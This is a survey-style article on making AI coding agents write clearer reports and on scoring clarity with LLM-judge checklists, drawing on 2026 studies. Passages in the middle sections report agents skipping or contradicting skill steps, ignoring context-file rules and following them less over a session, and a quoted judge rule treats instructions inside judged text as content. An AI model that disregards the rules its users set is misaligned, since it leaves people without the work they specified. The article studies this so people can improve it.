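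Dash's *Better Documents* describes what the skill checks for. If the document asks for something, the request should be obvious, and any deadline should come with a reason that matters to the reader. The main point should come first. Questions should be answerable, unlike "How can we do better?" in giant letters. The file name should help someone find the document later.

Dash also offers a small program that runs in the browser, and clearly states its limits. The program can count colours, find underlined text that isn't a link, and detect a file name ending in "_final_v2". It can also report how far into the text the first apparent request comes, such as 78% of the way through, but it can't tell whether that is the right request or whether readers know what the writer assumes they know. Those questions require a model that reads the text, and Dash warns that a small model on a laptop will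 answer them less well.

The skill is a single file, so it's easy to adopt. But the agent grades its own draft, and it may not know enough about the readers to do that well. After two hours in the code, an agent can easily assume its readers know what "the offset check" is.

Questions work better when the agent can find the answer in the draft. For example, Sanglard (2026), in *My agent.md to improve LLM-assisted code quality*, asks whether the title of a commit message completes the sentence "If applied, this commit will…" "Fix bug" passes and "Fixed bug" fails. His other commit rules, such as a 50-character limit for the title, are almost as definite, and a program could check most of them. In the same context file, he tells the agent to "use as few words as possible" in anything meant for people. That rule sets no minimum, so an agent that took it literally would write messages too short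 to understand without further explanation.

### A guideline based on what users want

These skills are based on their writers' own judgment or on an older book. For *Writing Better Software Explanations*, Obaidi, Kremser and colleagues (2026) instead asked users, to develop a guideline for short replies to people who are confused by an app, for example in response to a review.

The researchers screened 100 publications and selected 11 on what makes an explanation good. They then interviewed three people aged 21 to 25 who didn't work in IT, showed them sample explanations, and asked what they liked and disliked. After merging similar ideas, the researchers had 43 features, and 17 survey respondents rated how useful each one was. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −3 to +3. Features with a median of at least 2 went into the guideline as recommendations, and those with a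 median of −2 or lower went in as things to avoid.

Twenty-two features passed. Users wanted explanations that were relevant, concrete, short and logically ordered, with plenty of paragraphs and the name of a person or team to contact. They rejected emojis, humour, a romantic style and irrelevant advertising. Obaidi and colleagues left out the remaining 17 features because they got middling ratings.

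Some of the resulting advice is specific, such as putting greetings and links in their own paragraphs. Other advice is vague. "The explanation should be formulated in an audience-appropriate way" mostly restates the name of the feature and gives an agent little guidance. Asking users shows what they value, but someone still has to turn that into instructions.

The guideline also sets a target of 40 to 49 on the Flesch reading ease formula, where higher scores mean easier text. The researchers describe this as newspaper level, but on the usual scale for English, scores from 30 to 50 count as difficult. Models are also bad at hitting such targets. Jakob Nielsen, whose work Automattic Design cites, had to ask ChatGPT for 6th-grade text to get 8th-grade text. Obaidi and colleagues had similar trouble and used ordinary code to compute the score and count the paragraphs, and GPT-4o-mini to judge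 the other features.

They built the guideline into a writing tool and tried it with six developers from one company. Each developer got the facts as bullet points and wrote three explanations with the tool and three without it. Another 17 people then compared 12 pairs of explanations. In 204 comparisons, they preferred the version written with the tool 117 times and the one written without it 54 times, and rated the rest equal. Developers were 24% faster on average with the tool, but that could be chance because there were so few explanations.

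Users clearly liked the tool's texts better, but we can't tell how much of that is due to the guideline because the developers didn't test GPT-4o-mini without it. Users rated how satisfied they were, but nobody checked whether they could now use the app.

### A worked rewrite

Suppose the agent that fixed the wrong dates in reports writes the pull request description below. In it, an "offset" is the part of a time that gives its difference from UTC, such as −05:00 for New York in winter.

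> The export code silently read timestamps without a UTC offset as server-local time, which could shift the dates in reports. With this PR, the report date normalization step checks for an explicit offset and treats timestamps without one as UTC. The check is deliberately conservative, and legacy imports written before March may still appear one day early because the validator can't distinguish them from genuine UTC data. A backfill should fix that. I added regression tests, and the test suite passes locally.

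The text is invented, but each of its faults is one that users or researchers have reported. Applying the rules one at a time gives these changes:

| Rule | Change | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result first | A new opening sentence about wrong dates in reports | The reviewer learns what the change is for | None, but the agent has to supply the fact, since the draft never mentions it |
| One item, one name | "Offset check", "guard" and "validator" become "the code" | The reviewer doesn't look for three things | The reviewer isn't told that there is a separate check |
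| At most three words in a noun phrase | "Report date normalization step" goes | The sentence is easier to take in | A name the reviewer could have searched for |
| Active voice, condition first | "Timestamps… were silently read" becomes "If a time had no UTC offset, the export code read it…" | It is clear which code was wrong | None |
| Plain words for metaphors | "Load-bearing", "drifting" and "green" go | Readers outside the field can follow | "Load-bearing" may have meant that other code relied on the assumption |
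| Omit needless words | "The guard is intentionally conservative" goes | Five fewer words | The reviewer can't tell that the agent chose this behaviour on purpose |
| Complete sentences | "Regression coverage added" becomes "I added tests for this fault" | It is clear who did it | Three more words |

The sentence "A backfill should address that" needs more than a rule. "Backfill" is a programmer's word for a script that fills in missing data in old records. "Should" could mean that the agent expects the script to work, that somebody ought to write it, or that somebody already has. AminBlg's rules require the agent to replace "should" with "must", state a fact or delete the sentence. Any of the three could be wrong if the rewriter has only the text. Say that the agent knows it wrote no such script. The result is then:

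> This change corrects wrong dates in reports, except for some older records. The export code read times without a UTC offset as the server's local time and gave no warning. It now reads them as UTC. Records imported before March can still show a date one day too early, because they contain local times without an offset, which the code cannot distinguish from UTC times. A script can add the missing offsets, but I did not write one. I added tests for this fault, and all tests pass in my local copy.

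The new version is longer than the old one (97 words instead of 84), but its average sentence dropped from about 17 words to 12. Measuring only total length would make the rewrite seem worse. "Except for some older records" makes the first sentence longer and less punchy, but the sentence would be false without it. "In my local copy" also has to stay, because the tests may behave differently elsewhere.

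A reviewer who knows the code can easily accept the first and last losses of meaning in the table, but the missing warning about other code could matter to them. If the warning is true, the agent should keep it as a plain sentence: "Other parts of the export code also make this assumption." A sales manager wouldn't want that sentence or need most of the second paragraph. The rules can't determine what to keep, because that depends on the reader.

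### Simplicity and precision

This problem is worse for specialist terms, because a simpler word often means something slightly different. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, Im and Färber (2026) had GPT-4o-mini simplify expert summaries of computational linguistics papers. Readers with a background in science or engineering, but not in computer science, then compared the two versions. They found the simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 comparisons and its sentences simpler in 70. They judged the two versions equally natural in 42.

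Computer scientists then edited 47 of the summaries and restored many of the technical terms. GPT-4o-mini had changed "computational lexicon" to "computer-based dictionary" and "syntactic information" to "grammar information". A computational lexicon is data for programs that process language, but a computer-based dictionary sounds like something people use to look up words. The experts kept the model's plainer wording where it didn't change the meaning.

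Other changes in the published examples are worse than blurring. One summary reported a score of 86.6% on F1, a measure that balances wrong answers against missed ones. The simplified version called this "an accuracy of 86.6%", but accuracy is a different measure. Another changed an "arbitrary threshold" to a "chosen limit", which omits that the researchers had no particular reason for their choice. The intended readers said these versions were easier to understand, but they are also the least able to notice such errors.

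Readability formulas don't detect them either. The model's summaries scored 48.5 for Flesch reading ease and the experts' scored 40.9. Both scores are within the range that Obaidi and colleagues recommend for writing to confused app users.

Im and Färber asked readers which version seemed easier but didn't test what they had understood. They also never showed those readers the experts' versions, so we don't know how much the restored terms would have put them off. The readers most often marked strings of nouns, unexplained abbreviations and specialist terms as difficult. An agent can break up a string of nouns or spell out an abbreviation without changing the meaning, so only specialist terms force a choice between simplicity and precision.

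The agent can often keep a specialist term and explain it. L1nefeed asks for one definition of any term that isn't common English. GPT-4o-mini did this when it described a calculation as "very complex and difficult (NP-hard)", which gives computer scientists the exact term and tells other readers enough to continue. Each explanation adds a few words, so this works best when the guideline also tells the agent to leave out terms the reader doesn't need.

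## Do agents follow the guidelines they are given?

Agents follow written guidelines only part of the time. An agent may never load the guidelines, or may load them and ignore some of the rules. It may also follow a rule at first and drop it later, or follow it literally without making the text clearer. Most of the evidence comes from coding rules, because a program can check those easily, so conclusions about prose are inferences. A few studies tested rules about wording and manner, mostly on older models.

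### Skills that agents never open

*OpenSkillEval* (Ying, Ai and colleagues, 2026) installed popular skills for a range of agents and asked them to make slides, posters, charts, web pages and data reports. At first the tasks didn't mention the skill, as is usual when people install one and forget about it. In a random sample of 100 tasks per agent, agents opened the SKILL.md file about 48% of the time on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 opened it only about 20%.

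When the researchers added a line telling the agent to use the skill, the average rose to 94%. Even with that line, Opus 4.6 opened the skill in more than 95% of presentation tasks but in fewer than half of the chart and report tasks. Ying and colleagues suspect that this model opens a skill only when the task seems to need one. If so, it is less likely to open a writing skill, because a fluent model can write a summary without help.

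Even after opening a skill, agents skipped some of its steps and did the opposite of others. Many popular skills did not improve results, although runs with a skill used roughly three to five times as many tokens as runs without one.

Some skills are hard for agents to find because their descriptions are unclear. Hong and colleagues judged 32% of 238 popular skills to have a confusing description, one that left out what the skill does, when to use it, or the keywords that would help an agent match it to a task. The average skill file had 10.5 of the 26 faults they looked for. In 94% of files, nothing discouraged the agent from skipping required steps, and 69% had no step for checking the output. Skill authors rarely removed a fault once it was in a file.

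These figures are approximate, because about a fifth of the faults the detector reported in a hand-labelled sample were false alarms. Hong and colleagues also didn't measure whether agents do worse with a faulty file, and some of the advice behind the 26 faults may not matter.

### Rules that agents load and ignore

A context file avoids the loading problem because the agent gets its text in every session. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents follow these files in real projects. They used one language model to extract explicit instructions from 621 versions of context files. Another model wrote a small program to check each instruction whose effect would be visible in the changed files. They ran the programs on 6,541 commits made by GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. Only 2,053 instructions had both a working program and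 a commit to run it on.

Agents followed the average instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to. But they followed 54.4% of instructions every time, 37.3% never, and only 8.3% some of the time. This split is partly because an instruction with one relevant commit can only score 0% or 100%. However, 86.2% of instructions with at least five relevant commits also had one of those two scores. So someone who finds that an agent follows three instructions still knows little about whether it follows the others in the file.

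Voria and colleagues inspected 94 of the checking programs and found that 27 didn't test what the instruction required. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the context file as a literal requirement, which understates how often agents follow instructions. Many programs also reported success when there was nothing to check, which overstates it. Without a baseline run, we can't tell how often an agent that followed a rule would have done the same thing anyway.

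The instructions closest to prose were about documentation, which agents followed 60.2% of the time on average, and the development process, which they followed 34.0% of the time. The development process instructions include rules on formatting commit messages, but there were only 50 of them, and the gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers dropped instructions with little data.

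*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) tested rules about how an agent talks. It analysed more than 9,000 replies from GPT-4o, a much older model, in conversations that helped young adults think about their careers. With students, the system prompt included an instruction to be concise, and 24% of replies had at most two sentences. With a later national sample, a rewritten prompt specified one or two sentences, and 72% of replies complied.

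The agent followed rules about manner much less closely. The second prompt asked for "gently challenging" questions, but the agent challenged people in 1.2% of its replies, compared with 1.1% under the first prompt, which didn't ask for this. The second prompt also told the agent not to automatically validate everything, yet it praised or reassured people in 52% of replies. The rate was 84% under the first prompt, which had a milder warning, but the participants were different too, so the change in prompt may not explain the drop.

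Agents can also break rules that include a number. The first prompt allowed only one question at a time, but 39% of replies asked for several answers.

In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), all seven models followed the instruction "use unambiguous language" at least 99% of the time, which seems to contradict these results. Even the small Llama 3.1 8B got a perfect score. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, probably rates almost any competent text as unambiguous, in which case the score doesn't show whether the instruction changed anything.

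### One rule in four wordings

In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wording of a rule affects whether agents follow it. Their rule required the comment "# @tracked" directly below the first line of every Python function the agent added or changed. They put the rule at the end of the existing context file in 86 tasks from ten projects, and ran each task three times with each wording. A session counted as compliant only if every such function had the comment.

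| Wording | The rule in short | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Add the comment to every function you add or modify | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
| Explained | The same, plus the reason: an audit system uses the comment | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| Conditional | If you add or modify a function, add the comment | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| Prohibitive | Never add or modify a function without the comment | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

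A fourth model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, stayed below 1.5% whatever the wording. The other three all followed the conditional rule less often than the direct or explained one, although every wording requires the same thing. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that a conditional rule is easier to overlook because the agent must first notice that its action meets the condition.

Giving a reason helped gpt-oss-120b, hurt Sonnet 5 and made no difference to Opus 5, so that comparison supports no general advice. Wording also mattered far more for Sonnet 5, whose rates ranged from 17.3% to 71.6%, than for Opus 5, whose rates ranged from 64.2% to 78.0%. A team that changes models should therefore test its rules again.

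The experiment tested each type of wording with only one sentence, so a difference in results could come from the particular sentence rather than the type. "Never… without" is also a double negative, so its poor result with Sonnet 5 may not apply to a simple ban such as "never write 'delve'". A code comment is either present or missing, whereas an agent can follow a style rule in nine sentences out of ten.

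If the result carries over to prose, guideline authors can remove some conditions without changing the meaning. For example, "If you write a commit message, put the result first" can become "Put the result first in every commit message". Other conditions have to stay, such as the one in "define a term if the reader may not know it", because text that defined every term would be tedious to read.

### Rules that fade during a session

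*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested a similar comment rule in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6. No model added the comment without the rule. The length of the context file had no detectable effect on compliance. Agents marked 60% of functions when the file had 25 lines and 64% when it had 500. Moving the rule within the file or splitting the file into several had no detectable effect either. Compliance was still 64% when a second file forbade such comments.

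The agent did obey the rule less often as it wrote more code, with the odds falling by an average of 5.6% per additional function. At that rate, an agent that starts with a 70% chance of obeying has about a 57% chance ten functions later. The decline was uneven, though. One of the three longer tasks showed no overall downward trend. In another, which involved building a dashboard, the agent marked 98% of the functions in one kind of file when they were among the first three it wrote, but 14% when they were the sixteenth or later. McMillan noticed the pattern only after collecting the data, so somebody should repeat the test.

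Nepal and colleagues found the same decline in prose. Early in a conversation, 82% of replies stayed within the two-sentence limit, but after the fifteenth turn only 62% did. The agent did worst in an activity that required it to collect three plans with several details each, so a more demanding task may explain part of the drop.

McMillan's study of file length tracked obedience to only one rule, so it doesn't show that people can add rules freely. According to *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026), agents get rapidly worse at following instructions as the instructions accumulate. The files grow because agents occasionally fail and people add rules to prevent the same failures. The decline in instruction following is a reason to be wary of a skill with 53 writing rules, although nobody has tested how many style rules an agent can handle.

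### Obeying the letter only

There is little direct evidence on how often agents satisfy a style rule without helping the reader. Dividing words by sentences in Nepal and colleagues' figures gives about 15 words per sentence when the agent was told only to be concise, and about 18 when it was limited to two sentences. The agent may have met the limit partly by packing more into each sentence. But the difference is small, and different groups of participants used the agent under each instruction.

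*Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (Miller, 2026) reports much higher compliance from Claude Sonnet 4. Seven rules in the system prompt banned the first person, greetings, apologies, hedges like "it seems" and other signs of a human speaker. Miller ran 390 short conversations about programming with the rules and 390 without. With the rules, the number of banned expressions fell from 1,233 to 33, and 93.1% of the conversations contained none. So a model can closely follow prose rules about recognisable words, at least in conversations with two replies, as these had.

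The answers also became 49% shorter, and Miller didn't check whether they had lost explanations and warnings as well as filler. The rules require the model to replace a hedge with a plain statement such as "unverified", but an answer that only deletes the hedge also passes the search for banned expressions.

An agent can also follow a plain-language rule and still write unclearly. For example, "The fix is done. It is for dates. It uses UTC." meets a limit of 20 words per sentence, but a reader still doesn't know what was wrong.

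### One observable behaviour per rule

Voria and colleagues advise writing each rule as a command that requires one concrete behaviour, without qualifiers like "when appropriate". Nepal and colleagues make the same kind of change to the prompt they studied, replacing "Do not be overly agreeable" with a limit of one affirming clause per reply. They say this makes violations noticeable, but don't claim that agents will obey the new rule more often.

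Here is one style rule for an agent's final message in three wordings:

- "Communicate outcomes clearly."
- "If you changed how the program behaves, explain this early and mention limitations when appropriate."
- "Start every final message with a sentence that says what changed for the user."

An agent can decide that nearly any draft satisfies the first wording. The second has a condition and two requirements, and the agent has to work out what "early" and "appropriate" mean. Anyone can see whether the agent followed the third. For example, "I looked at the export code and found several problems" fails, and "Reports now show the correct dates" passes.

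The third wording doesn't cover limitations, so they need a separate rule, such as "End every final message with what you did not test." The third wording also doesn't suit tasks in which the agent only answered a question. The author can add a condition for those tasks, which risks lower compliance, or choose a broader requirement, such as stating the result.

### A separate revision pass

In a revision pass, an agent applies the style rules to a finished draft. This might help with rules that agents follow less as a session goes on, particularly if a second agent revises the draft, because it reads the rules at the start of a short session. None of these studies tested that. The first agent can also revise its own draft if the task ends with an instruction to open the writing skill and use it. Ying and colleagues' results suggest that an explicit instruction like this would at least get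 most agents to open the file.

Nepal and colleagues propose using a second model when no wording of the instructions seems to produce the desired behaviour. Its only task would be to raise one counterpoint per conversation, and the software would record how many counterpoints reached the user. A model that revises agents' reports could have an equally narrow task, such as finding things that the draft calls by two names.

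A broad request to improve the text is riskier. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with a model's help had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves. A revising agent that writes this way could add the strings of nouns that the guideline was supposed to remove. After any revision, the first agent should check that the facts are unchanged.

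### Programs that reject a draft

Some rules can be enforced by a program, so they don't depend on the agent following them. A hook is a small program that runs automatically at a set point, such as when the agent tries to save a commit. If the commit's title is longer than 50 characters, the hook can block the commit and show why, and the agent has to try again. Voria and colleagues suggest hooks and automated project checks for conventions such as the format of commit messages. Miller uses hooks to search for banned words as a backup to the written rules, and a human reader catches what both miss. Automattic's list of banned words works in a similar way.

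The checks also need testing. Miller had to leave "hello" off the list of greetings because 92% of its 148 appearances in ordinary answers were inside code. The search also counted "could be shorter" as a hedge, though it was a plain statement about a piece of code. More than a quarter of the checking programs that Voria and colleagues inspected were wrong, so an author should try a new check on several good and bad texts before letting it block anything.

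A person or an LLM judge still has to decide whether the first sentence gives the result, or whether "the guard" and "the validator" refer to the same thing.

Rejection can also make a text worse. A title limit does little harm, because the details can go in the body of the message. But if a hook rejects a sentence for having 26 words, the agent can pass the check by deleting "but I did not test this". For sentence length, a warning that lets a reader decide is safer.

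## How is clarity turned into a checklist that a model can score?

LLM judges tend to agree with one another more when they answer specific yes-or-no questions about a text than when they rate its clarity from 1 to 5. But the questions have to be worded so that different judges interpret them the same way. The score also depends on how many questions the judge answers at once, what it sees besides the text, and how its answers are combined.

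### Why ratings from 1 to 5 are unstable

A judge that rates clarity from 1 to 5 has to decide how much weight to give faults such as an unexplained abbreviation or a result left until the last paragraph, and what separates a 3 from a 4, so two judges can find the same faults and give different scores. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) suspect in *CheckEval* that these two decisions are why judges agree so little on ratings.

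Models can still apply a scale differently when every grade is defined. *WRAVAL* (Benedict, Butler and colleagues, 2026) scored rewritten messages on three-point scales that defined every grade. Given identical prompts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 penalised the spacing around emojis and treated "good morning" and "Hey" as different in meaning, while the older Sonnet 3 was more lenient. Both models are now several generations old.

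### CheckEval step by step

CheckEval replaces the rating with a list of questions. People first split the quality they want to measure into parts. For summaries of news articles, Lee and colleagues split fluency into formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. They chose these parts by hand because models confused fluency with other qualities, such as coherence.

They then wrote at least one question for each part, phrased so that "yes" always meant a better text. The question for readability was "Is the summary easy to read, without unnecessary complexity?" GPT-4o added related questions and more detailed ones. For example, it derived a question about the spelling of proper nouns from one about spelling. The list for fluency grew from four questions to 39.

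GPT-4o then filtered the list, removing questions that belonged under another quality, repeated an earlier question or dealt with trivial points. This left 35 questions for fluency. Filtering raised the average correlation with human scores on the summaries only slightly, from 0.479 to 0.482.

Finally, the judge answers each question with yes or no, and the score is the share of yes answers. For example, 15 yes answers out of 20 give a score of 0.75. An author can trace a low score to the questions that got a no.

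Lee and colleagues tested this with 12 now-old models as judges, all versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and GPT-4. The judges scored news summaries from the SummEval dataset and chat replies from Topical-Chat. They also scored summaries from a third dataset, QAGS, but only for factual consistency with their sources. The table compares CheckEval with G-Eval, a widely used method that asks for a rating. It gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the judges agree perfectly and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance.

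| Judges | Summaries, rating | Summaries, checklist | Chat, rating | Chat, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| Three large open models | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Three GPT-4 models | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| Three small models | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Judges have fewer ways to disagree on a yes-or-no question than on a five-point scale, so the researchers also converted G-Eval's ratings to "high" or "low". Alpha for all 12 judges on the summaries rose only to 0.11, so the format doesn't seem to explain the gap. But the gap can be much smaller with Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement. On the chat replies, kappa was 0.38 or 0.39 for the converted ratings, depending on whether the middle rating counted as high or low, and 0.45 for the checklist. For the three best judges, it was 0.58 for the converted ratings and 0.57 for the checklist.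 The checklist probably makes judges more consistent, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the statistic.

Yes-or-no checklists work best on short texts. If the first half of a report is clear and the second half isn't, neither yes nor no is a good answer to "Is the message clear?" For an agent's long report, whoever writes the checklist can ask about specific parts, such as the opening sentence, or score each section separately.

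### Plain language in Australian government statements

Most Australian government bodies must publish a statement, in "clear, plain language", on how they use AI. For *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, Pan, Gong and colleagues (2026) collected 101 of these statements in November 2025. They took four criteria from the government's style manual and had GPT-5 score each statement 0 or 1 on each criterion, with a reason. For comparison, GPT-5 also scored 50 other public documents from the same departments' websites.

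| Criterion | AI statements that passed | Other documents that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday words and simple expressions | 0% | 6% |
| No jargon, and abbreviations explained | 5% | 14% |
| "We" and "you" used appropriately | 52% | 64% |
| Inclusive language | 100% | 100% |
| Average total out of 4 | 1.55 | 1.84 |

The statements do seem hard to read. They contain phrases like "data-driven decision augmentation", and many use "ICT" without spelling out "information and communication technology". But the checklist is little help in judging which statements are worse. None passed the first criterion and all passed the last, so the totals differ almost entirely because of pronouns.

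The first criterion also doesn't say how many difficult words a statement may contain. The average statement has 554 words, so a strict judge can find a word to object to in each one. The words that counted against the statements included "utilise", but also "assess" and "prepare", which most adults know.

To check GPT-5, an experienced researcher marked ten of the statements by hand. The two sets of marks agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and Pan and colleagues accepted GPT-5's verdicts on the rest. This kappa is weaker evidence of GPT-5's reliability than it looks. If it pools all four criteria, and the researcher passed statements about as often as GPT-5 did, a judge that answered no, no, yes, yes to the four criteria every time, without reading the statements, would get a kappa of about 0.73.

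None of the four criteria asks whether readers can find what they need, as ISO's definition of plain language requires.

### Communication criteria for coding agents

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops the Qwen models, includes a set of criteria for judging what coding agents do when no user feedback is available. Seven of them concern communication. The judge scores each from 0 to 4, and every level has a short description. These are the two ends of each scale, slightly reworded:

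| Criterion | Scores 4 | Scores 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Conciseness | Concise and high-density | The user would probably ask for a rewrite |
| Format | Exactly what the user required | The opposite of what the user required |
| Usable commands and steps | The user can copy and run them | Nothing the user can act on |
| Status | Clear on what is done, not done or risky | Misleading or missing |
| Next steps | Clear | The work can't continue |
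| Earlier context and preferences | Carried over accurately | The same complaint comes up repeatedly |
| Consistency | Statements and actions agree | Contradictions confuse the user or cause errors |

The criteria on status and next steps cover facts that a developer needs and that style rules usually leave out. A separate criterion, in a group about reliability, covers whether the agent's claims about testing are true.

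The conciseness criterion works against plain language because it gives the top score to "high-density" text. Clark and colleagues found that recent models already pack too much into their sentences. A judge using this description could score "every behavioral test was verified red against the original" above a longer sentence that more people understand. None of the seven criteria covers whether the reader knows the terms, so the rest of the list would not correct for this.

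### Rules for a good criterion

The examples in this table are invented. Each bad version breaks the rule beside it.

| Rule | Bad | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement | The summary states the cause and the fix. | The summary states the cause of the fault. (The fix gets its own criterion.) |
| A named reader | The summary is easy to understand. | A programmer who has not seen this project would know every term in the summary. |
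| Evidence in the text | The agent tested its change thoroughly. | The summary says which tests the agent ran. |
| No double negatives | Are there no terms that are not explained? | Is every specialist term explained? |
| A stated exception | Every abbreviation is written out. | Every abbreviation is written out at first use, except units and file formats. |

If a criterion requires a summary to give both the cause and the fix, a summary that gives only the cause fails, and its author can't tell which half was missing. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) advises splitting most criteria that contain "and". Splitting can also make the total score slightly more accurate. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) judged whether a coding agent had succeeded by asking three questions: Did it meet the requirements? Did its output have the right format? Were the logs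 free of errors? Each question alone was between 75.2% and 76.4% accurate, and the three together were 78.3% accurate. Part of that gain may come just from averaging three answers.

A criterion for a single task can include the correct answer, so the judge doesn't have to work it out. *Rethinking Rubric Generation* gives "Mentions the capital city of Canada" as a bad criterion and fixes it by adding "is Ottawa". Similarly, "states the correct cause" can become "states that the code read times without an offset as local time".

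Negative wording can make a question ambiguous, even in published checklists. One of CheckEval's questions is "Are there no major grammatical errors?" A judge that finds no major errors could reasonably answer "no", which counts against the text. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) phrases every criterion so that meeting it is good, so its criteria about faults begin "The response does not". Other checklists describe a bad behaviour and subtract points when it occurs. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tells its judge that awarding such a criterion means the bad behaviour happened. Either convention works, but an author who confuses the two will give points for faults.

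A good criterion also separates better texts from worse ones. The Australian checklist couldn't do this when every text got the same verdict. *Rethinking Rubric Generation* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the model should fail about half of the criteria. But a criterion that nearly every text passes, such as "names any data the change deletes", is still worth keeping if failing it would be serious.

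If a judge's verdict on a criterion changes between runs, agent-exam's *Writing judges*, a guide to testing skills, recommends making the criterion more specific or adding a short example of a pass and a fail. It advises against switching to a stronger model, claiming that wording matters far more. The guide gives no measurements to support this, but rewording is cheaper to try first.

### What a program should count

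A program should check any criterion that doesn't require understanding the text, such as a limit on sentence length or a list of banned words. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a program when the program can extract the relevant content and compare it with a known target, and uses a language model when the answer depends on meaning.

Answering "Is each term explained before the text uses it?" requires judgement. The judge has to identify which words the reader would find unfamiliar and recognise an explanation in any wording. A program can detect that a statement uses "ICT" without "information and communication technology", but not whether a later phrase explains "human-in-the-loop". The program can list every abbreviation, and the judge can then decide which ones the reader needs explained.

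### One criterion per call, or all together

A judge can score the whole checklist in one call or one criterion at a time. *Autorubric* (2026) recommends separate judgments, partly because of the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the scores that a model or a person gives to others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 12 LLM judges on student essays. On the traits that both the judges and two human raters scored, no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more susceptible human.

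A judge's verdict on one criterion can also depend on which other criteria are in the same prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) had judges score medical conversations on up to ten criteria each, both separately and together. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways for 89% of the criteria, but all its verdicts matched for only 36% of the conversations. Repeating an identical evaluation changed at most 2% of verdicts, so randomness explains little of the difference. Changing the order of the criteria could also change a verdict.

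Judging all criteria together seems to hurt weaker judges more. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that it lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, measured as agreement with the majority of three stronger models rather than with people. The small model Qwen2.5-3B marked more criteria as met when given them all at once, particularly those in the first part of the list. The larger GPT-OSS-20B changed much less. The texts were answers to medical and scientific questions.

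In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used newer models to compare judging each criterion in a separate call with judging all of them in one call. Their main conclusions held either way. Using one call cut the cost by about 45% for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and by 18% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. For eight criteria and a few dozen short texts, separate calls are the safer choice and are usually cheap enough. Anyone who uses one call should keep the criteria and their order the same for every text.

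### Verdicts and explanations

Ratings can be more repeatable than yes-or-no verdicts, though CheckEval's results might suggest otherwise. Zhang and colleagues compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on the same narrow criteria, and the ratings were more repeatable in seven of eight settings. Using ratings lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy in all four of its settings but raised Qwen2.5-3B's in three of four. So the problem with "rate the clarity from 1 to 5" may be more the breadth of "clarity" than the scale.

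Papers differ on whether a judge should explain its verdict before or after giving it. *RubricArmor* (2026) prompts the judge to give a short, concrete reason before the verdict. But Zhang and colleagues got the best accuracy in five of eight settings when the judge gave its verdict first and then explained it. They suggest that a weak judge can write a wrong explanation and then stick to it. Many current models reason before they write any answer, so the order may matter less for them.

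Whichever comes first, the explanation should point to something in the text. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* requires the judge to cite evidence for every criterion it passes. If the judge can't decide a criterion, it reports that as a fault in the checklist. For a clarity criterion, the judge can quote the sentence that states the cause, or a term that the text doesn't explain.

### What the judge should see

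A judge needs the criterion, the text and a description of the reader. It should also see the log of the agent's work, but only for some criteria. For example, it can't tell from the text alone whether "all tests pass" is true, so *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* requires the log for any claim about what the agent did.

For criteria about understanding, including the log can lead the judge to score unclear text as clear. With a log of 59 actions, the judge may be able to identify "the offset check" when the reviewer has no idea what it is. agent-exam includes the log by default but lets authors leave it out, which makes sense for a criterion like "a programmer who has not seen this project would know every term".

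The judge also needs instructions on how literally to apply each criterion. *RubricArmor* tells it not to add requirements that the criterion doesn't state, and to treat any instructions inside the text as part of what it is judging. Zhang and colleagues instruct the judge that when a criterion lists examples after "such as", the text doesn't have to include all of them.

### Equal or weighted totals

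Zhang and colleagues combine the verdicts with this formula:

score = Σ wₖzₖ / Σ max(wₖ, 0)

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and zₖ is 1 if the text meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. With equal weights, the score is the share of criteria met. A criterion that describes a fault has a negative weight, which counts in the numerator but not in the denominator. Suppose three criteria have weights 3, 2 and 1, and a fourth, making a false claim about testing, has weight −2. A text that meets the first two, misses the third and makes the false claim scores (3 + 2 − 2) / 6 = 0.5.

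Giving some checklist questions more weight than others doesn't necessarily make a score more accurate. Lee and colleagues used a fifth of the SummEval data to estimate how much each question should count for the total to match human scores. The weighted totals matched human scores better than equally weighted totals for only two of the 12 judges, so they kept equal weights.

A total can also hide a serious failure. A summary that meets seven of eight equally weighted criteria scores 0.88, even if the one it fails is "says which records are still wrong". Giving that criterion more weight lowers the score, but the other criteria can still make up for the failure. If a fact is essential, it's better to report the criterion that checks for it separately and require every text to pass it.

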